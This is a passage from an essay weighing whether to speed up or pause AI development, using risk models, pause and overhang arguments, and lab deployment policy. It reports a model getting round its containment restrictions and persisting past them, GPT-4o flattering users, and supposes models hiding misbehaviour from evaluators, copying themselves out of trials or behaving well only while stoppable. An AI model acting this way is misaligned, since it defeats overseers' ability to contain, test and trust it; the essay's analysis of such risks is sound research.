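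An accelerationist can fairly reply that slow trials don't make delay harmless. If every later step takes as long as before, starting a year late still means finishing a year late, and the delay leads to just as many deaths, only further in the future. This argument holds where medicine lacks good ideas, but not where it already has more than laboratories can test. A team with a three-year backlog of promising molecules loses almost nothing if the next batch of suggestions comes a year late, unless the newer AI is much better at picking which molecules to test first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In fields where the backlog is growing, more laboratories and faster trials may save more of the 62 million than an earlier model release would, and nobody in this dispute objects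 to either.

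## Does going faster raise or lower the total risk?

The break-even for a year's delay assumes that waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, or at worst changes nothing. But waiting could also make one more likely, because humanity already lives with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If better technology would eventually bring those dangers under control, each extra year before it arrives is another year in which they could cause a catastrophe. Going faster would then reduce the risk from them. Other risks come with each step in developing the technology, however long the step takes. Going faster doesn't reduce those risks, and may increase them by making developers less careful.

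### Risk per year and risk per step

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the danger of staying in a situation a state risk and the danger of moving to a new one a step risk. Asteroids are a state risk, because the total chance of an impact grows with each passing year. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. But AI also creates some state risk, because a deployed agent can go wrong on any day it runs.

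Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period of 50 years with a hazard of 1% a year. The total risk is

1 − e^(−hazard × years) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

Doubling the speed of progress cuts the period to 25 years. If the yearly hazard stays at 1%, the total falls to about 22%. If the hazard doubles, the total stays at 39%, and if it quadruples, the total rises to about 63%. Slowing down has the reverse effect:

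| How the yearly hazard responds to speed | Half speed (100 years) | Original speed (50 years) | Double speed (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| Rises in proportion to speed | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Rises with the square of speed | 22% | 39% | 63% |

So the dispute is about whether doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard.

### Growing rich enough to be careful

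The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner have made the most careful case that speed lowers risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world whose yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced its technology is. Faster progress takes that world through the same levels of technology in less time. This reduces the total risk if the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough; if it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So acceleration can't hurt, and the worst policy is to stop, because a society that stayed at a yearly risk of 1% would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the yearly risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

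This simple model doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people who expect it to fall have mostly just asserted that it will. In their second model, the hazard eventually falls because safety is a luxury. New technology raises both the hazard and potential consumption, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Poor societies accept the danger because they badly need the extra consumption. Richer ones need it less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries grew rich.

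This only works if well-being levels off as people get richer, meaning that the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1. The amount of risk society should accept in Charles Jones's model depended on the same coefficient. If it is 1 or below, the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with macroeconomic estimates. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe.

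Jumping ten years ahead in technology today raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the jump skips only ten years, each with a hazard of little more than 0.1%. If the jump itself carried more than about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, humanity would be safer without it. Many people who work on AI would put the added risk of rushing it by a decade well above that. Bostrom once reasoned similarly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's discussion of his book, he was wary of fast progress in computer hardware because he thought the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

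Keeping the hazard falling in this model also means giving up much of the possible growth in consumption. With the simulation's values, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but in the long run the planner allows only 0.8%. Faster growth is safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention Marc Andreessen's manifesto as an example of opposition to heavy AI regulation, and say that nothing in their paper supports such a view.

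### Where the result fails for AI

For step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The rows of the table above correspond to a ζ of 0, 1 and 2. If policy doesn't respond, faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. In Jones's model of AI, ζ is exactly 1, so speed doesn't affect the risk incurred in reaching a given level of technology.

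This changes if the planner responds well to danger, becoming more cautious as the hazard rises. With the simulation's other values, the dividing line then moves from 1 to 5, which would make speed safer under almost any plausible assumption. But the higher line applies only once society has started to make sacrifices for safety, which doesn't happen in the simulation until about 2049. It also depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some safety equipment has to be bought separately for every laboratory. AI safety involves both kinds of measure, since a good method of inspecting models may work on many of them, but every new model still needs its own tests.

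The theorem about state risk also requires everything to speed up together, including safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard rises with the level of technology, and safety measures divide it by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. An AI industry that doubles its pace while regulators and safety teams keep their old pace is closer to this counterexample than to the uniform speedup the theorem assumes.

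Real policy may be far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do much too little about existential risk even by conventional economic standards. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that countries will pay for dangerous technology at any level of wealth if they fear being conquered without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in general terms that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of growth. That is more reassuring about a danger spread over a century than about AI, where a short failure at the wrong time might be enough. An accelerationist could answer that AI will make people rich much faster than 2% a year. That may be true, but people would have to become richer, and therefore more cautious, before the dangerous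 systems arrive.

The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) retains the general conclusion that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage from it quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that there can be a maximum safe speed when hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Neither statement establishes whether AI development already exceeds that limit.

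### Pausing early and pausing late

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the same distinction to AI alone. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, that period carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Three-quarters of the cumulative danger comes in the last three months.

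Slowing down alone does not help in Gan's model, because the lab takes the same steps but spends more months operating risky systems. A delay helps only if people learn from it. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and under that assumption a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk to 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess of what regulation could achieve, so the result is not evidence that pausing works.

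If the year of research taught nothing, an early pause would raise the total risk only from 75% to about 76% by Gan's figures, because the early system is not very dangerous. A pause at the end would be much riskier. Operating the final system at the safety level reached by going full speed carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month. Bostrom's plan to hurry to AGI and then pause puts the main pause late, so on Gan's figures it is a good plan only if the lab can keep the system confined during the pause.

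The 75% estimate is high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for such outcomes. At 5%, a wasted year at the start would matter even less, but a successful year could also remove less risk.

### What piles up during a pause

Bostrom lists the overhang argument among the ways a pause could backfire. Suppose a government halts the training of stronger models, but chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the halt ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and capabilities jump. The world also misses the chance to get used to the weaker systems that would have come first. In the extreme case, the halt lasts until somebody can build a dangerous system on an ordinary home computer, and then nobody can enforce the halt.

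By a rough estimate, the same budget could go about 15 times as far after a two-year pause. This assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithms by a factor of about 3, the rates given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At the top of that range, the same budget would go about 6,000 times as far.

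These figures assume that new ideas keep arriving at the old rate, which would depend on what the government halts. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and checked how many needed less computing power than various legal limits would allow. It concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports the overhang argument. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research suggesting that better algorithms may need ever larger training runs and experiments to develop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further, treating computing power for experiments as the only driver of new algorithms, an assumption made partly for simplicity. If that assumption is right, fewer chips would mean fewer new ideas accumulating during the halt.

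Critics also doubt that a backlog of ideas would quickly turn into capability. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. Many improvements also have to come in sequence, because researchers need to see one working before they can attempt the next, so some of the catching up could take almost as long as the progress would have taken without a pause. There is little historical support for sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases where an important input kept improving while the technology stood still. In the LessWrong discussion of the study, its author called overhang uncommon. Land speed records showed something like it for a while, and the US navy may have too between the world wars. The parallel with AI is loose, because none of these technologies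 could help to design its own successor.

Even a large overhang matters only if somebody can use it suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that what developers could do without a limit is irrelevant if the limit is stable and no one can evade it. A government could also lift a limit gradually. In Gan's model, growing computing power even helps. If it quadruples in a year, a lab that restarts a year late can follow its original path using 12.5% of its computers instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research. In the version where the lab devotes everything it can to safety, the risk falls to 8% even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan first assumes. However, the lab's customers get nothing until the end of the 30 months, and a company would be under heavy pressure to use the spare computers for something more profitable.

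The overhang argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that speed is safe. Suppose ten years of steady progress carry a step risk of 1% a year, or about 9.5% in total, and compare this with a five-year halt after which developers make the same progress in five years. If doubling the speed only doubles the hazard, the total is still 9.5% and the catch-up adds no risk. If it quadruples the hazard, the total is 18%. So the burst is worse only if haste is disproportionately dangerous, which is also the main reason not to rush. (Someone could object to the burst only because it gives society less practice with weaker systems, but faster progress without a pause also shortens that practice.) The overhang argument is therefore a reason to prefer steady progress to stopping and starting, but not a reason to speed up.

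### Whether safeguards can keep up

How much speed affects the hazard depends on how quickly people can deal with each new capability. Capability time is the time between important capability changes, and response time is the time it takes to notice a new danger, find a remedy and put it into use. Suppose there are ten such changes, each with a response time of one year, and each adds a hazard of 1% a year until people have dealt with it.

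If one team deals with the changes in order, taking a year for each, and they arrive at least a year apart, each is dangerous for one year. The total is ten dangerous years and a risk of about 9.5%. If the changes arrive every six months, the team falls behind. The tenth change arrives after five years, but the team doesn't finish dealing with it until halfway through the eleventh year. The dangerous years then add up to 32.5, and the risk rises to about 28%. With a separate team for each change, the total stays at ten years at either pace. If AI helps the single team deal with each change in six months, the total at the faster pace falls to five years and the risk to about 5%.

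Going faster can make the world safer if response times shrink along with the time it takes to develop new capabilities. It makes no difference if response times stay the same and there are enough people to work on every problem at once, and it is dangerous when problems have to queue. A team can fall behind for a while without disaster if its safeguards were generous to begin with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about the "capability-control gap" and adds that the gap may already be unsafe even if it isn't growing.

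Capability time could become very short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI research effort could grow more than tenfold a year over a decade. It also gives roughly even odds that, once AI can do AI research, software progress will accelerate as each improvement speeds up the next. Response time includes many steps that software can't speed up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and decide how to respond, and that workers who lose their jobs need time to retrain. Under pressure, politicians may also pass hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. The paper acknowledges that rapid progress might prompt governments to act sooner, and that better forecasting by AI could help them prepare.

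Gan's scenario allows a similar comparison for the technical part of the response. To keep the monthly hazard below about 5%, the lab has to cut the final system's danger by a factor of 57, or halve it nearly six times. With every computer working on safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the work needs at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 a rival would need to catch up if the lab stopped advancing. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

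### Does AI speed up safety research too?

Gan wrote in November 2026 that nobody had measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. There is also no good evidence on the simpler question of whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. Chan and colleagues report that about half of new code at Google is AI-generated, but say it is unclear how the two compare.

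Safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. Researchers can make a model more capable by scoring each attempt on a benchmark and keeping what works. But when they try to make a model safer, it may be hiding its misbehaviour, so a good score could mean either that it has become honest or that it has learned to conceal more. Faster research also produces more code and more decisions for people to check, and those people may lose touch with how the systems work.

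But AI has some advantages for safety work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and that a company can watch them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human employees. AI can read much of this material and flag whatever needs a person's attention. That would help people notice problems sooner, though someone would still have to fix them.

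Some accelerationists say that safety research can't get far ahead of the most capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents their argument fairly. On this view, researchers can't be sure that what they learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI would therefore slow alignment research too. As evidence, *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory.

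That is good evidence that safety researchers need capable models, but it doesn't show that they need stronger ones before they have finished studying the current ones. A lab can stop training stronger models while its safety teams continue to work on those it has, as Gan's policy requires and as Bostrom recommends once AGI exists. The argument is strongest where researchers have nothing useful left to learn from today's models, and showing this would require evidence about particular research problems.

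However much AI could help safety research, companies must still give that research people and computing power. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, and promised the team responsible 20% of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it never kept the promise. In Gan's full-speed scenario, safety research gets 5% of the computing power and capability research gets 50%. If AI made both kinds of research three times as productive for the same computing power, safety research would still have a tenth as much computing power as capability research.

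Companies could collect much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend testing AI systems separately on safety tasks and capability tasks, and surveying staff in both kinds of team about how much time AI saves them. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without, would take more effort but be more reliable, since people often misjudge how much faster a new tool has made them.

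## Do we learn more by releasing AI systems or by waiting?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908, a government could easily have changed car design, but nobody could have foreseen the smog. Decades later, when the smog was obvious, cars were hard to change because cities had grown up around driving.

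Both sides can use Collingridge's argument. If only use reveals the harm, developers should release early, while they can still change course easily, but if wide use makes a technology hard to change, they should wait until they know more. The case for waiting depends largely on how literally one takes Collingridge. Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes him as writing that a new technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted", which would make waiting pointless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the milder claim that the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control are often in tension. On that reading, waiting may teach developers something, though it is unclear how much.

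### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, argues for iterative deployment. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so the lessons of one release should help with the next. If AGI were instead going to arrive in one sudden leap, developers would learn little about it from weaker systems, and could only practise by treating those systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2.

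Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post would lead OpenAI to favor releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point about the history, since OpenAI published GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions over nine months, which looks a lot like iterative deployment. His worry about the burden of proof matters more, because if Collingridge was right, such evidence hardly ever exists early on, and a company that needs it before holding back a model will nearly always release.

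OpenAI's best-known lesson from a release came in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published a fuller explanation, which Willison (2025) likened to the report engineers write after an outage. OpenAI wrote that its test results had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured it. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the good ratings from users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

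The release revealed a fault that the tests had missed, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A release may not have been the only way to find it, since a test for flattery would have taken little effort. OpenAI planned to add more testing of this kind afterwards. The small trial missed the fault because people who are being flattered tend to give good ratings, which made the fault look like a success. A trial can only reveal harms that participants notice and dislike, or that the developer has thought to measure.

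OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a more careful version of the policy. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work alone for very long periods, and monitored what the model did. It sometimes got round the restrictions meant to contain it, a problem the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest minor. It then restored limited access.

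OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that use reveals things tests miss, but no customer had access to this model, and OpenAI could withdraw it from everyone who had it on the day it chose to. That supports small, monitored trials much more than wide release. Sam Altman still makes a broader claim. He told the DealBook conference in November 2026 that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* story. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, while accepting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

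### Launch, try or wait

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system now or wait. The system has a 90% chance of being safe, and people could use it in two periods. A safe system yields a benefit of 1 in each period at full scale, or 0.1 at a tenth of that scale. A dangerous one yields no benefit and does irreversible harm, totaling 20 if it ever reaches full scale and 2 if it never exceeds a tenth.

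If the company launches at full scale immediately, the expected value is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

It could instead run a trial at a tenth of the scale in the first period and launch fully in the second if it finds nothing wrong. Suppose the trial detects a dangerous system 80% of the time. The value is then

0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.43.

Or it could keep the system in the laboratory for one period and then launch if nothing has turned up. If time alone reveals a danger half the time, this is worth

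0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = −0.1,

and if time reveals a danger 90% of the time, it is worth 0.7. Never launching is worth zero, so a company that expects to learn as little as in the first case would do better to drop the system.

Waiting is therefore either worse than useless or the best choice, depending on how much people learn while they wait. It is better than the trial once it reveals dangers more than about 77% of the time. If both methods found danger equally often, say 80% of the time, waiting would be slightly better, at 0.5 against 0.43. The trial yields 0.09 in the first period but does 0.16 of expected harm in the cases where it finds the danger, which waiting avoids. A trial is worth running only if people learn enough more from it than from waiting to make up for this difference.

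The company can learn from a trial and from laboratory research at the same time. If its laboratory found half of the dangers that the trial missed, detection would rise to 90% and the trial would be worth 0.61.

Other assumptions matter as much as the detection rates:

| Assumption | Launch fully now | Trial first (80% detection) | Wait (50% detection) | Wait (90% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
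| As above | −0.2 | 0.43 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| The chance of danger is 5%, not 10% | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| The company can withdraw a dangerous system after one period, with half the harm done | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A trial of a dangerous system does as much harm as a full launch | −0.2 | −1.01 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

At a 5% chance of danger, launching immediately is best. Launching immediately also beats the trial if the company can withdraw the system, because full use is then a large experiment that the company can stop. Accelerationists think most AI products fit those two rows, while the alignment-first side fears that much stronger systems will fit the last one. If a dangerous system can copy itself out of the trial, the trial is the worst choice in the table because it brings all the harm of a full launch and little of the benefit.

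If the system stays useful for longer, each extra period adds 0.9 to every option that ends in a launch. This can make launching worthwhile, but it doesn't change how those options rank, so it gives no reason to launch sooner.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out what a regulator should do when people learn both by doing and by waiting. They describe a technology by its level, meaning how far a firm has developed or deployed it, and by the date. People learn by doing when the firm raises the level, and by waiting when time passes at the same level. Some facts emerge only through both. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology for several years, so neither a quick large rollout nor a long small trial would reveal it.

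The model represents irreversibility by letting the firm raise or hold the level but never lower it. Caution has value because a firm that holds back today can still go ahead tomorrow. The technology is either good or bad, and raising the level increases society's gains or losses accordingly. The firm's incentives differ from society's because it either bears less of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

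Suppose the company in the worked example has to pay for only a quarter of any harm. A full launch is then worth 1.3 to the company and the trial only 0.85, so it chooses the full launch, even though society loses 0.2 on average.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may raise the level in each period. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. It rises faster when the evidence is reassuring and stops rising when the evidence is bad. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and may choose any level. In the example, if waiting reveals only half of the dangers, the cap would be a tenth of full scale in the first period. The regulator would lift it in the second if the trial had revealed no danger.

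Their first theorem shows that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how biased it is. In the worst case, the firm knows no more than the regulator, and nobody could improve on the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm knows more, it may go slower than the cap, which the regulator should welcome, because a firm that undercounts harm slows down only when it has seen something alarming or hopes to learn something important. Suppose the company in the example privately discovers that the chance of danger is 50%. Even though it bears only a quarter of the harm, it would expect to lose from either a trial or a launch, so it would stop on its own.

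A firm that expects the regulator to change the rules later may act now to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their second theorem that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive cap both gives the same guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to replace it at any later point. If the regulator also paid the firm to reach the limit, for example, it would later do better to drop the payments, because a firm that wants to stop early often has a good reason.

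Neither theorem shows that AI is moving too fast. If the regulator thought the danger small enough, the right cap might be so high that no firm would reach it. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and a regulator who understood the firm well might do better on average with a tax. The model has only one firm, with no competitors at home or abroad, and the regulator can see its level and enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months now looks premature, because stronger models had done no significant harm by June 2026 and had taught people a great deal.

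They also consider a second use of waiting. While the firm holds back, researchers may find a way to make a bad technology safe, or governments may pass laws that do so, and both are harder once the technology has spread. The same kind of cap is still the best policy. Altman now says something similar. After a security breach by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, he said that AI might need pacing to give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

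### Learning only by waiting, or only by doing

Two earlier models each allow one kind of learning, and they give opposite advice. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that we learn about a new technology's risk only as time passes. If the technology will lead to a disaster, the disaster becomes apparent at a rate of 5% a year, however many people use the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In the paper's illustration, that chance starts at 20%, and by its formula it falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

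Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back. A careful planner therefore lets the sectors where it could do the least damage adopt it first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only in sectors where the damage it could do would exceed everything it produces there. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other, which resembles Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste*, is that when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. Where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

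The 40-year figure depends heavily on the 5% figure, so it isn't a forecast for AI. If dangers came to light ten times as fast, the planner would need only two quiet years, instead of 20, to reach the same confidence.

Acemoglu and Lensman agree with Koh and Sanguanmoo that firms that ignore part of the harm will move too fast. They add that such firms may adopt AI in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be very profitable. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for a social media platform.

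The economist Joshua Gans objected to the idea that we learn about AI's harms just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with a model in which people discover a harm only by using AI. In that model, which has two periods, people are more likely to find out whether AI is harmful when more of the economy adopts it in the first period.

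Suppose the harm, if there is any, is five times the benefit, and the second period counts as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If it learns by doing and can reverse course, it should adopt AI everywhere at once even when that chance is as high as 33%, because the first period doubles as an experiment. (The formula in the 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where the derivation gives a plus, and would put the limit at 50%.)

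If society can't reverse course, the best choice in Gans's model is a partial rollout. With a 15% chance of harm, working through his equations gives a first-period rollout of about 71%. A society that expected to learn nothing would choose 100%, but one that expects to learn holds back to avoid being stuck with a mistake. With a 22% chance, the best rollout is about 44%, where a society that expected to learn nothing would choose none, because adopting some AI is a way to find out whether it is harmful. With lab learning, nobody has a reason to adopt early in order to learn.

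The disagreement is partly about which harms the economists have in mind. Gans is mostly concerned with familiar harms such as job losses and misinformation, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, describes the replacement of workers as hard to judge without real use. A laboratory can't reproduce a labour market, but it can test whether a model will help someone make a virus or break into a server, and finding that out through public release would risk serious harm.

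Both papers use schools as an example. Gans points out that a short test might show only that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, and miss the personal tutoring that comes later. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once a chatbot is established in secondary schools, nobody may be able to remove it, even if it clearly harms learning. Both could easily be true, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A trial in some schools, with others as a comparison, would reveal much of what Gans wants to know without committing every school to AI.

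### What researchers could do with more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) thinks proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

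In the worked example's terms, Amodei thinks waiting used to resemble the 50% column and now resembles the 90% column. Nobody has measured either figure, but his reasoning is plausible. An accelerationist could point out that researchers have this material only because companies kept building after 2023. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the 2023 pause would have taught us a lot, but it isn't an argument against studying the present models first.

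The time gained by waiting also has to go to the right work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use it for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". Amodei (2026) makes some commitment of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This work is closer to preparation than to learning, and six weeks is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

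The most serious objection is that lessons from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. Suppose a year's study of current models would reveal a danger 90% of the time if the next model were just like them, but the lessons carry over in only 60% of cases. The chance of detecting the danger then falls to 54%, and waiting does slightly more harm than good. For waiting to beat the trial, the lessons would have to carry over about 85% of the time.

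OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For example, its earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. Its new long-running model often kept trying, and tests designed around shorter tasks missed what it did next. Someone who had studied only the earlier models could reasonably have concluded that the restrictions worked.

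This objection also applies to iterative deployment, since watching millions of people use today's model is still studying a weaker system. It's a reason to keep the steps between models small, so that each one resembles the last, and to run monitored trials of the new model itself. But a trial would not catch a system that behaves well as long as people can still stop it and causes harm only after the full launch.

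Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that Amodei's year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Neither man has shown how he arrived at his number of years. Researchers could at least check how well lessons from the current model carry over to the next by listing the failures they expect and comparing the list with what happens. OpenAI's July 2026 account comes close to such a check, and it found that the old tests missed important failures and that OpenAI could build better ones only once it had the new model to study.

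## Can markets correct an autonomous system after its release?

A fault found after release keeps causing harm until someone fixes it. Accelerationists expect most such faults to be fixed by market correction, meaning the repair of a released system through customers' choices, competition, reputation, liability and insurance. This has worked fairly well for kettles and cars, but it may work less well for an agent that acts without anyone's approval and earns the money it needs to keep running.

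### The case for letting competition find the faults

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", Hayek added that competition is valuable because nobody can predict its results. If a committee knew in advance which firm would make the best product, it could order from that firm without any competition.

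This is a strong argument against trying to settle everything before release. To get a booking agent's aims right beforehand, a safety team would need to know what a dental receptionist in Leeds needs from it and which of its mistakes would infuriate her patients, and nobody at an AI company knows that. If twenty firms sell twenty agents, she will find out and drop the bad ones.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned a similar view into a rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He would keep victims' right to sue, product recalls and laws against fraud, but wants these remedies applied after harm occurs. He reasons that policies built around the worst outcomes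 also prevent the best ones, and that people don't notice the loss of products that were never made.

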